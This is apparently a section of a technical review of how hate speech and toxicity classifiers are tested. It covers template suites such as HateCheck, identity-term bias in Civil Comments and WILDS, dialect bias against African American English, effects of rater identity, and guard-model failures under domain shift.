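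The best-known suite is HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. It has 3,728 short English test cases covering 29 behaviours, which the team chose after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society. The invented examples below show some of these behaviours.

| Behaviour | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | "I have never hated immigrants" | Non-hateful |
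| Negated praise | "No immigrant deserves respect" | Hateful |
| Counter-speech | "Anyone who writes 'immigrants are scum' should be ashamed" | Non-hateful |
| Abuse of an object | "I hate this bloody printer" | Non-hateful |
| Altered spelling | "I h4te immigrants" | Hateful |
| Reclaimed slur | A gay writer's proud use of an anti-gay slur | Non-hateful |

The test cases come in contrasting pairs or groups, so a classifier that flags every case containing a hostile word does not score well. Separate results for each behaviour show which one needs work, while an overall accuracy figure combines them.

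Röttger and colleagues tested classifiers built on the language model BERT and two commercial services. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) summarises two of the problems the suite exposed. Classifiers wrongly flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs, and the BERT models made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

### Current language models on the same sentences

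Wang and Song ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four general-purpose language models that they instructed to act as hate speech classifiers. All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful cases) between 0.953 and 0.966.

Wang and Song looked for differences between groups using the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. For each template, they compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six. On the 325 hateful templates, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against the other groups, a difference of about 27 sentences. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. The fourth model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, missed only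 two of the hateful sentences about women.

The models also had to explain their verdicts. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It switched in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so these explanations are weaker evidence than the errors themselves.

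Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet the gaps for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't include immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. A platform that writes its own policy for a guard model should test each group separately, because naming a group in the policy may not be enough to protect it.

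GLM wrongly flagged non-hateful sentences about Black people more often than those about other groups, but the gap was smaller when the sentences were the same for every group. Across all of HateCheck's non-hateful cases, it flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 cases it wrongly flagged about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.8 points. There were only 96 non-hateful templates, so this excess amounts to three or four sentences.

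One model, MiniMax, still had difficulty with counter-speech. It flagged 27 of 173 cases that quoted or mentioned hate speech in order to oppose it, and the errors were spread evenly across groups. In some of its explanations, it identified the text as a quotation but still treated the quoted words as objectionable.

Some of HateCheck's labels are wrong for testing toxicity classifiers. All four models gave the wrong answer on the same 26 cases, and 24 of those were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels this sentence non-hateful because it does not attack a protected group, but it is toxic by Perspective's definition, so a toxicity classifier that correctly flags it is marked wrong. Anyone using HateCheck to test a toxicity classifier should leave out or relabel these cases of abuse.

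### Guard models and reclaimed slurs

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested several guard models on reclaimed slurs, one of the behaviours HateCheck isolates, but used 300 social media posts instead of template sentences. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, also flagged many of them, and it usually categorised both reclaimed and derogatory posts as hate.

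The tested systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from slightly below chance to weak, even for general-purpose models (a Cohen's kappa of −0.10 to 0.30 across all systems, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was lowest for the slur reclaimed by Black speakers.

Some of this failure comes from the test's set-up. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a classifier given only the post lacks that information. WildGuard was also designed mainly to judge conversations with chat assistants, so free-standing posts differ from its intended input. Still, a platform that used it to moderate such posts would remove all of the reclaimed speech in this sample.

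Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy as text, so Chance and Chang could add a sentence exempting reclaimed language. This lowered the average violation score by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model's F1 score for identifying reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the risk of missing real abuse also rose.

### HateCheck's successors

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages, with 36,582 cases written by native speakers. It has 27 tests for most languages and 25 for Mandarin. It omits reclaimed slurs and slurs with an innocent second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

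*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 English templates into each language, and native speakers corrected the results. Local experts used each country's laws to choose the groups, so the Philippine and Vietnamese versions include people living with HIV, whom HateCheck does not cover.

OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the 12 models in all four languages, with F1 scores from 80 in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. DeepSeek's model scored between 66 and 77. The models generally handled threats, slurs and hateful profanity well, but did badly on counter-speech and negated hate. Extra training on hate speech from social media improved results on counter-speech in several languages, although accuracy often stayed below 50%. In some languages, this training made the models worse at recognising implicit hate.

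Another successor, HatemojiCheck, has 3,930 short statements that test how classifiers handle hate expressed with emoji. Lees and colleagues' larger model classified 90.8% of them correctly, but only after further training on a companion data set, so the figure does not apply to the classifier Jigsaw deployed.

Training on test cases of this kind can also make later results misleading. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) trained a classifier on some of HateCheck's cases and found that it improved mostly on closely related behaviours. It did worse on ordinary hate speech data, a sign that it had adapted to the style of HateCheck's sentences. HateCheck has been public since the end of 2020, so developers of current language models may have trained on it unintentionally. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of good performance than it was in 2021, though a clear failure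 is still evidence of a problem.

### Short sentences and real use

Template tests are useful mainly because changing one word isolates its effect, as in Wang and Song's results for GLM. But the sentences are simpler than most of what people write. Ng and colleagues had a language model write a second set of cases with more slang and about 50% more words per case. On these, o3's F1 score fell in all four languages, including from 89 to 82 in Indonesian and from 83 to 75 in Tagalog. Some of the drop is probably due to worse labels, because native speakers disagreed with the intended labels more often than with those of the template cases. A few weaker models did better on the longer cases, so template tests overstate some classifiers' performance and understate others'.

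A list of identity terms also misses other ways of referring to a group, such as Jigsaw's examples "same-sex marriage" and "people who do not believe in any god". A classifier could handle every term on the list correctly and still misclassify comments that use phrases like these.

A template test can look more precise than it is because it contains so many sentences. If a classifier mishandles one template, it will probably make the same mistake with dozens of words in the slot, and those errors amount to little more than one observation. Wang and Song therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole templates instead of individual sentences.

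A template test also doesn't measure how often an error occurs in use. Suppose a classifier flags every harmless sentence of the form "I am a gay man". If one comment in 100,000 takes that form, the fault causes ten wrong flags per million comments. On a support forum where one comment in 50 takes that form, it causes 20,000 per million. The template test gives a 100% failure rate in both cases.

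Template tests are usually defended as the only affordable way to test for bias against small groups. Jigsaw had people label 450,000 real comments for the groups they mentioned, and used a model to preselect some of the comments so that more of them would contain such mentions. Only 2,499 comments mentioned transgender people, and about 530 of those were toxic. At that rate, finding 1,000 mentions requires labelling 180,000 comments, or 1.8 million for a group mentioned a tenth as often. The English template set has about 1,540 sentences for every term, however rarely people use the term.

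Good templates take work, however. Ng and colleagues had three native speakers check each of 16,415 cases and discarded about 5% because they were mistranslated or made no sense in the local culture. The amount of work depends on the number of languages and patterns, not on how rare the group is.

The reply makes a convincing case for using templates to find large faults tied to particular words. Jigsaw's comparison supports it, because the terms with the worst results in the template test corresponded to the groups with the worst results in real comments. The real comments also revealed more bias and larger differences between groups than the templates did.

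## Tests on real comments labelled for the groups they mention

The real comments in Jigsaw's comparison come from Civil Comments, a platform that ran the comment sections of news sites until it closed at the end of 2017. Raters judged each of the 1.8 million comments "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". For 450,000 of them, raters also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and picked groups from a list covering gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability.

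### What the real comments added

In the template test, TOXICITY@1 scored sentences about gay people too high but still ranked the toxic ones above the harmless ones. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* found that it also ranked real comments about them poorly. Among comments of under 100 characters that mentioned gay or lesbian people, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. A customer could correct for uniformly high scores by setting a higher threshold for comments about the group, but no threshold can separate toxic comments from harmless ones when their scores overlap this much.

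The template tests had barely detected bias on comments mentioning Black people, but in the tests on real comments it was among the highest for any group. Bias was also among the highest on comments mentioning gay or lesbian people and Jewish people. It was lowest on comments mentioning men, Christians and Asian people.

TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 on short comments about most groups. The exceptions included Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless training comments. The two versions differed much less on comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added mostly short training comments, among which the imbalance was greatest, so the fix may not have carried over to longer ones. The template sentences are also short, and the large gain on them for "gay" overstated the improvement on ordinary comments.

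### How a group's name becomes evidence

In Civil Comments, the odds that a comment is toxic are about 0.09 to 1 overall and 0.40 to 1 if it mentions gay or lesbian people, so a mention multiplies the odds by about 4.6. If the rest of a comment's wording suggests a 20% chance that it is toxic (odds of 0.25 to 1), a model that treats the mention as separate evidence raises the odds to 1.14 to 1. That is a 53% chance, enough to flag the comment at a threshold of 0.5.

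Inferring toxicity from the mention of a group can be accurate on average for the site that supplied the training data, but it penalizes people who mention the group harmlessly. On a support forum for gay teenagers, where few comments that mention gay people are toxic, the inference would also be wrong on average. This kind of identity bias can therefore get worse when a classifier is moved to a site where people talk about the group differently.

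*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) trained a classifier that uses only which words and word pairs a comment contains. It was trained on Civil Comments, with toxic and harmless comments given equal weight overall. Its lowest accuracy for any group was 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people, and it wrongly flagged the other 56% of them as toxic.

### WILDS and the worst group

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for measuring how distribution shift affects models, turned the identity-labelled comments into a standard test called CivilComments-WILDS. A comment counts as toxic if a majority of its raters, of whom there are at least ten, judged it toxic. All comments on a given article go into either the training data or the test data, so a model cannot gain from having seen the same discussion in training. Most of the comments date from a single year, so the set is poorly suited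 to studying drift over time.

The test covers eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white. It treats toxic and harmless comments about each identity separately, which makes 16 overlapping groups, and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{a,\,y} P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{identity } a,\ \text{label } y)$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's prediction. Splitting the results by label shows differences that overall accuracy can hide, since a classifier can be equally accurate on two identities while wrongly flagging harmless comments about one and missing attacks on the other.

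DistilBERT reached 92.2% average accuracy with ordinary training but only 56.0% on its worst group. *WILDS* then tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y) \mid g\big]$$

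where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\ell$ for the loss and $g$ for the group. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight and multiplies it after each batch of comments by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.8, then with $\eta = 1$ their next weights are 0.35 and 0.65.

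The best version in *WILDS* sorted comments into four groups by toxicity label and whether they mention Black people. It raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%, while average accuracy fell to 89.9%.

Most of the gain from 56% to 70% did not depend on identity labels. Training the model on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, without those labels, raised worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The remaining 0.8 points are well within the variation between training runs. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and the ordinary model missed many of them. For example, its accuracy on toxic comments that mention "other religions" was 57.4%. The gain is therefore mainly evidence about missed toxic comments, not about harmless mentions of a group.

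The table shows errors for each identity, which provide evidence about how classifiers treat harmless mentions. The classifiers are DistilBERT models trained with a simpler form of group DRO that balances only toxic and harmless comments. The share of toxic comments comes from the test set, and the training data has similar proportions.

| Identity mentioned | Share of comments that are toxic | Harmless comments wrongly flagged | Toxic comments missed |
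|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 9.4% | 7.4% | 30.8% |
| Female | 13.8% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
| Other religions | 14.9% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
| Male | 15.4% | 11.6% | 24.9% |
| Muslim | 23.3% | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| LGBTQ | 27.5% | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| White | 28.2% | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Black | 31.5% | 27.8% | 20.4% |

The false positive rate closely tracks the share of toxic comments across groups, as expected if the model uses the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity. The two groups with the most false alarms also have the fewest missed toxic comments. This counts against another explanation, which *WILDS* raises, that comments about some groups are harder to judge, because harder comments should produce more errors of both kinds. Results for comments about white people are almost as bad as those for comments about Black people, so the pattern does not only affect minorities.

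*WILDS* merged some identities to have enough comments for reliable estimates. It put Jewish people, for whom Jigsaw had found some of the strongest bias, in "other religions" with Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. A classifier could therefore do badly on comments about Jewish people without lowering the reported figure much.

### Is UTC's 82.6% comparable?

Lees and colleagues reported far better results for UTC, the smaller of Jigsaw's two new models. After further training on Civil Comments, without a robust training method, it reached 94.2% on average and 82.6% on the worst group. They suggested that longer pretraining, training on other toxicity data and greater size might explain the improvement. A small version of Google's multilingual model mT5 reached 81.8% on the worst group, so UTC's design probably contributed little.

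The comparison with DistilBERT may not be fair. Lees and colleagues describe their figure as the lowest accuracy among eight identities and do not mention the split by label. If they didn't use it, their test was much easier. A classifier that flags nothing scores 0% with the split but about 68% without it, because about 68% of the comments about Black people are harmless. Without the split, the models in the table above would score about 74% on their worst identity.

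Later results also suggest that the two measures differ. *UNMASK* (2026) used all 16 groups and found that ordinary training gave worst-group accuracies of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, two language models larger than DistilBERT. UTC's pretraining alone is unlikely to explain its lead of more than 20 points over both.

### Newer training methods

DFR, the best method in *UNMASK*, keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on more balanced data. It brought both BERT and RoBERTa to about 72%, barely above the 70.0% that DistilBERT had reached six years earlier. Published figures are not always comparable, even when papers name the same data set. For example, one experiment in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses a coarser version with four groups.

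Robust training can also depend heavily on clean labels. When *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) flipped labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 69.0% to 57.6% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 50.1% with 30%. Worst-group accuracy for the AFR method, which ended up weighting all comments almost equally, fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. The likely reason is that mislabelled comments produce high losses, so a method that concentrates on high losses learns more from the wrong labels.

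A method that improves a group's result on one metric may have exchanged one kind of error for another. Surana found that giving rare groups extra weight and using group DRO both raised BPSN AUC for all eight groups compared with ordinary training. But both methods lowered BNSP AUC for every group with enough toxic comments to measure it. For comments mentioning white people, the extra weight cut BNSP AUC from 0.95 to 0.83. Subgroup AUC hardly changed. The models had lowered the toxicity scores of comments about a group relative to other comments, without getting better at separating toxic from non-toxic comments about that group.

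At a threshold of 0.5, the error rate for comments mentioning white people was 20 to 22 percentage points above the background rate under all three methods. One harmless comment read "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks." The model with ordinary training scored it 0.68, and the other two scored it 0.98 or more. Setting a separate threshold for each group left the gap for white people almost unchanged and widened the gap for Muslims from 9 to 11 points.

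Surana's group DRO results may understate what the method can do. He had to make the weights change very slowly, and comments that mention no group still carried 83% of the total weight.

Many sites would send doubtful cases to a human moderator. When Surana's ordinary model set aside the 30% of comments with the lowest confidence scores, its error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. For comments mentioning white people, the error rate stayed at 14% or more however many comments were set aside, because many of the model's mistakes had high confidence scores. That estimate comes from only 276 test comments, but *WILDS* cites an earlier study which similarly found that letting a model abstain can worsen its results for small groups.

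These figures don't transfer to other kinds of text. On HateXplain, a set of social media posts, the ordinary model's AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, close to guessing. Some of the drop comes from the labels, because Surana counted only hate speech as toxic there and treated merely offensive posts as harmless.

### Bias against a dialect

Labels for the groups a comment mentions cannot show whether a classifier penalises particular groups of writers. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested whether classifiers penalise African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

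Twitter accounts do not usually state the owner's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. They used a model that other researchers had built from census figures and 60 million tweets with location data, and applied it to two widely used sets of labelled tweets, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. The more a tweet resembled African American English (AAE), the more likely raters were to call it offensive in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive in the larger one (0.35).

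Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Among tweets that raters had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller set labelled 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the classifier trained on the larger set, the equivalent rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0% and 4.5%.

Overall accuracy would not have shown this, because the classifier for the smaller set was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). The tweets in that set came from searches for terms in a hate speech database, and raters called 77% of them offensive. In such data, a classifier that labels nearly all AAE tweets offensive is usually right.

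The team then ran both classifiers on tweets not selected for toxicity. In a set of 56 million tweets, the first classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The second classifier's averages for "abusive" were 24.6% and 11.4%.

Davidson and colleagues found the same tendency that year in all five Twitter data sets they examined. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, the open-source Detoxify models and three sentiment tools on YouTube and Twitter text and on interviews with speakers. Most of the methods were biased against AAE expressions, so the problem extends beyond tweets and beyond classifiers trained on them.

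The main objection, raised in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, is that identifying a dialect from written text is contested, and that a dialect model trained on Twitter may have learned the same negative associations as the toxicity classifiers. If it treats swearing as a sign of AAE, for example, some of the correlation between AAE and offensiveness comes from how the model identifies dialect. Researchers also set different confidence thresholds for the model. In the large set, Sap and colleagues used only tweets with a dialect probability above 80%, whereas some experiments in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) assign every tweet to its most probable dialect.

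Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by also using 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race. The first classifier's average probability for "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by African Americans and 13.5% for tweets by white people. The ratio is about 1.5, down from about 2 with inferred dialect. One would expect a smaller gap even if the dialect model were sound, since many African Americans do not use AAE in every tweet, or at all. But the dialect model could also have inflated the first comparison.

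Both comparisons also have the same weakness as the results of Davidson and colleagues, which is that the groups might really differ in how often they write something offensive. Sap and colleagues assumed that they do not, and said that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The false positive rates do not require this assumption, but they do depend on the raters' labels being correct.

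To check those labels, Sap and colleagues asked new raters to judge 1,351 of the tweets. Raters who had no information about the author said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. When the researchers asked raters to consider the author's likely race, that figure fell to 30.1%, and the share of AAE tweets that raters themselves found offensive fell from 26.9% to 18.0%.

This shows that the labels depend on what raters know about the author, but it doesn't show which set of labels is correct. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have held back to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three-quarters of the raters were white.

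Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tried to remove the bias during training instead. They used adversarial training, which penalises the classifier if a second model can detect African American English (AAE) from the classifier's internal representation of a text. This substantially reduced false positives on AAE text with little loss of overall performance on hate speech.

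### Raters' identities and beliefs

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how labels vary with the rater. In the first study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in AAE and five with swearing. The participants also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

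Raters' beliefs predicted how offensive they found anti-Black posts better than their race did. Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs found the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). Black raters rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white raters 3.59, a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1.

The correlation with racist beliefs is partly circular, because one of the five posts argues that anti-Black racism is not a big deal. A person who agrees will score high on the scale and see little wrong with the post. A second study used 571 posts, of which 113 were anti-Black, and found the same association, but weaker. Conservative raters and those who scored high on racist beliefs were also more likely to call AAE posts toxic.

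The researchers then compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores matched the ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs better than they matched other raters' ratings. Since Perspective learned from averaged ratings, its scores for such posts may be too low by the standards of the people the posts attack.

*ModelCitizens* (2025) found that raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than group members did to posts targeting Asian people, but higher ratings to posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Hiring more raters from the targeted group would therefore raise the toxicity labels on posts targeting some groups and lower them on posts targeting others.

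Demographic traits may also be a poor guide to how an individual will rate. *Who and What?* (2026) looked for rater characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in each of three splits of its data. The only two that did so on their own were how acceptable the rater found it to see the particular comment and how strongly the rater thought a site should remove it. Neither explains much, because both are nearly toxicity judgments themselves. But the result suggests that a rater pool can match the population in age, race and gender and still give skewed ratings.

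### What the raters do to measured bias

False positive rates and BPSN AUCs are calculated as if the labels were correct, so changing the raters can change the measured bias even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose a classifier flags 30 of 100 comments that mention a group. General raters call 30 of the comments toxic, including 24 that the classifier flagged. By their labels, the classifier flagged 6 of 70 non-toxic comments, a false positive rate of 9%. Raters from the group call only 20 comments toxic, including 16 that the classifier flagged. By their labels, it flagged 14 of 80 non-toxic comments, a rate of 18%.

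If the same pool of raters labels both the training data and the test data, the test can miss a bias that the classifier learned from them. For this reason, the false positive rates that Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 probably understate the bias against AAE. Where raters had wrongly labelled a harmless AAE tweet offensive, the test counted the classifier as correct if it also labelled the tweet offensive.

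Random mistakes by raters can have the opposite effect and make a fair classifier look biased. For example, a perfect classifier might be tested on 1,000 comments about each of two groups, with 100 toxic comments about the first group and 300 about the second. If raters mislabel 3% of the comments, the classifier appears to miss 22% of the toxic comments about the first group and 7% of those about the second. Its apparent false positive rates are only 0.3% and 1.3%.

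Mistakes of this kind could explain much of the difference in missed toxic comments between those mentioning Christians and those mentioning Black people in the *WILDS* results, but very little of the difference in false positives, from 7.4% to 27.8%. The difference in false positives is therefore better evidence that the models treat a group's name as a sign of toxicity.

Reporting test errors separately against the labels of different kinds of rater would show how far a gap depends on who did the labelling, but it would be expensive at the scale of Civil Comments. In their second study, Sap and colleagues recruited six raters for each of 571 posts to compare only three groups (white conservatives, white liberals and Black raters), with two raters from each.

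## Controlled tests of a changed input

A classifier can also get worse because its input has changed in ways unrelated to which group a text mentions. To find out which changes matter, testers keep a trained classifier fixed, change one feature of the input and compare the results. In the strictest version, they compare results on the same texts before and after altering them. The topic and correct label stay the same, so only the alteration can explain a difference. In a looser version, they run the classifier on a second data set that differs from the first in some known respect, such as the platform the texts come from. This version uses texts that people really wrote, but two data sets almost always differ in several respects.

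### Altering the same texts

Lees and colleagues added misspellings to Civil Comments, affecting a growing share of the letters. Every model's AUC fell, but UTC had a higher AUC than the older Perspective model and two other models at every misspelling rate from 10% to 50%.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on new vocabulary by replacing one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", that left the meaning the same. If a model classifies the two versions differently, one classification must be wrong. Six models did so on more than 10% of the pairs, GPT-4o on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Perspective also had the highest macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes), at 70.7 out of 100.

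OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave every sentence the same label, so changing the input never changed the label. A useless classifier can therefore get a perfect consistency score, as it can with the counterfactual gap for swapped identity terms.

Altering texts in two ways can help testers choose between explanations for a classifier's failure. Guard models often miss a harmful passage in a long text, which could be because the text is long or because most of it is harmless. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in texts of about 250 to 32,000 tokens and found that the recall of 15 guard models fell by more than 50% on average as the texts grew. They then compared texts lengthened with harmless filler to texts lengthened by repeating the harmful passage, and traced the failure to the shrinking share of harmful text, not to length itself.

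The remedy they tested, splitting a long text into chunks, fits this explanation because it raises the share of harmful text in the chunk that contains the harmful passage. With settings chosen by text length, splitting improved the average result of six guard models by 22%. A test set of short comments could not have revealed the problem.

Many chat assistants search for documents and add them to the conversation before answering. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested five guard models on such conversations and found that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document made their verdicts significantly less reliable.

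### Mixed languages

Many people use more than one language in the same comment, a practice called code-switching. To test models on such comments, Lees and colleagues filtered two larger test sets for comments in which a language detector assigned at least 25% of the text to each of two or more languages. One set came from Perspective's production traffic and the other from a public Kaggle competition. They did not train the models further. The table shows each model's AUC.

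| Model | Production text (32,196 comments) | Competition data (1,664 comments) |
|---|---|---|
| Older Perspective | 0.716 | 0.752 |
| Jigsaw's multilingual BERT | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| mT5-base | 0.873 | 0.939 |
| UTC, smaller | 0.876 | 0.919 |
| UTC, larger | 0.902 | 0.945 |

The older Perspective used a separate model for each language, so the testers ran each comment through the model for its main language, or through the English model if Perspective did not support that language. About a quarter of the production comments contained Hindi in Latin letters and a fifth contained Indonesian, and the older version supported neither. Part of its deficit therefore comes from missing languages rather than from mixing languages.

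The test also has no matching comments in a single language, so it cannot measure how much mixing languages lowers the AUC. On the full production test set, the larger UTC model's AUC ranged from 0.819 for Indonesian to 0.977 for English. Its AUC of 0.902 on mixed comments is within that range, so mixing may not have lowered it at all. The result is better evidence for using one model for all languages, which handled these comments much better than a collection of single-language models did.

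Adding training data in one language can make a multilingual model worse in others. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained a version of the language model Qwen3 on about 650,000 English examples from 36 hate speech data sets. The trained model did worse on hate speech in other languages than the same model without this training.

### A new platform and a new definition

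Lees and colleagues tested a larger change with the hate speech task from TweetEval, a collection of Twitter benchmarks. The tweets come from HatEval, a 2019 competition to detect hateful language against women or immigrants. The models were trained to detect toxicity in comments sent to Perspective and had no further training on tweets. The table compares them with models trained on HatEval and with GPT-5-mini, which Edman and colleagues tested with instructions alone.

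| Model | Trained on HatEval | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older Perspective | No | 52.0 |
| UTC, larger | No | 55.1 |
| mT5-base | No | 57.7 |
| BERTweet, best run | Yes | 56.4 |
| Qwen3 trained on HatEval alone | Yes | 55.7 |
| Qwen3 trained on 36 data sets | Yes | 56.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 66.8 |

Lees and colleagues took these results as evidence that their methods withstand a change of domain, because the larger UTC model and mT5-base did about as well as specialised models such as BERTweet. But all of these scores are low. If 41% of the tweets are hateful, as in a sample of HatEval's training data, labelling each tweet by a coin flip would give a macro F1 of about 50.

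The specialised models are also a poor baseline. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) point out in *Self-Train, Then Buy* that tweets with certain hashtags or terms are labelled hateful at different rates in HatEval's official training and test sets. A model that learns these associations in training will misapply them to the test set. GPT-5-mini did about ten points better without that training, and the best published result is 70.8.

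A low score on this task also has two possible causes. For a text $x$ and label $y$, the data consist of

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

Moving from forum comments to tweets changes $P(x)$, the kinds of text that occur, while switching the target from toxicity to hate against women or immigrants changes $P(y \mid x)$, the label that a given text receives. As in HateCheck, a crude insult to a footballer does not count as hateful, but a politely worded call to expel all immigrants may.

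The second change can lower the score of a classifier that makes no mistakes. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 tweets are hateful and another 200 are rude but not hateful. A perfect toxicity classifier flags all 600, but only 400 of them count as hateful. Its F1 is 80 for the hateful class and 80 for the other, so its macro F1 is 80 instead of 100, even if it detects toxicity as well in tweets as in comments.

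To separate the two causes, raters would also have to label the same tweets for toxicity. The classifier's score against those labels would measure the effect of the new texts, and the difference between that score and its score against the existing labels would measure the effect of the new definition.

### From one data set to another

Most tests across data sets combine these two changes. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews the early ones, in which macro F1 often fell by around 30 points on a data set the model had not been trained on. For BERT, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points.

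Some of the apparent loss arose because the original scores were too high. Arango, Pérez and Poblete, whose work the review covers, found methodological errors behind two of the leading results. For one, researchers had used the test data to build the model's features. For the other, they had duplicated examples before splitting the data into training and test sets, which inflated the F1 score.

Models transferred better between data sets built in similar ways. Models trained on either of two Twitter sets collected with similar search terms did well on the other. Models transferred poorly between two other sets that used the label "hate speech" for quite different material. The review found no agreement on what makes a good training set. Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck credited good transfer to a high share of abusive posts, but in the tests of Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, the two sets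 that transferred best had the fewest abusive posts.

The problem persists in later models. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Shahi and Majchrzak, 2025) repeats an earlier warning that a model built on one platform is not guaranteed to work on another. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) found that Portuguese models trained on general social media almost entirely failed to detect toxicity aimed at minorities, which tends to be less explicit.

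Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on each of three English hate speech data sets and tested it on the other two, where its AUC averaged 0.672. Neither the classification threshold nor the prevalence of hate speech can explain such a low AUC. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, given only instructions and two examples, averaged 0.874 on the same test sets, although it may have seen these public data sets during training.

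Even a model that ranks texts well can put the cutoff between hateful and harmless in the wrong place. On HateXplain, one of the three sets, Llama 3 had an AUC of 0.877. But 35% of the labels it assigned with at least 85% confidence were wrong, and 99% of those errors were harmless posts labeled hateful. The model may have applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateXplain's raters did, or the researchers' rule for combining the raters' votes may have been strict. They counted a post as hateful only if at least two of its three raters did.

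A fairly small number of labels from the new data set recovered much of the lost performance. With 200 labelled examples, BERT's average AUC rose from 0.672 to 0.765, and with 2,000 it reached 0.891. Adding Llama 3's labels for other examples helped most when human labels were few, raising the average at 200 human labels to 0.865. When BERT instead trained on its own confident predictions, its average fell to 0.647.

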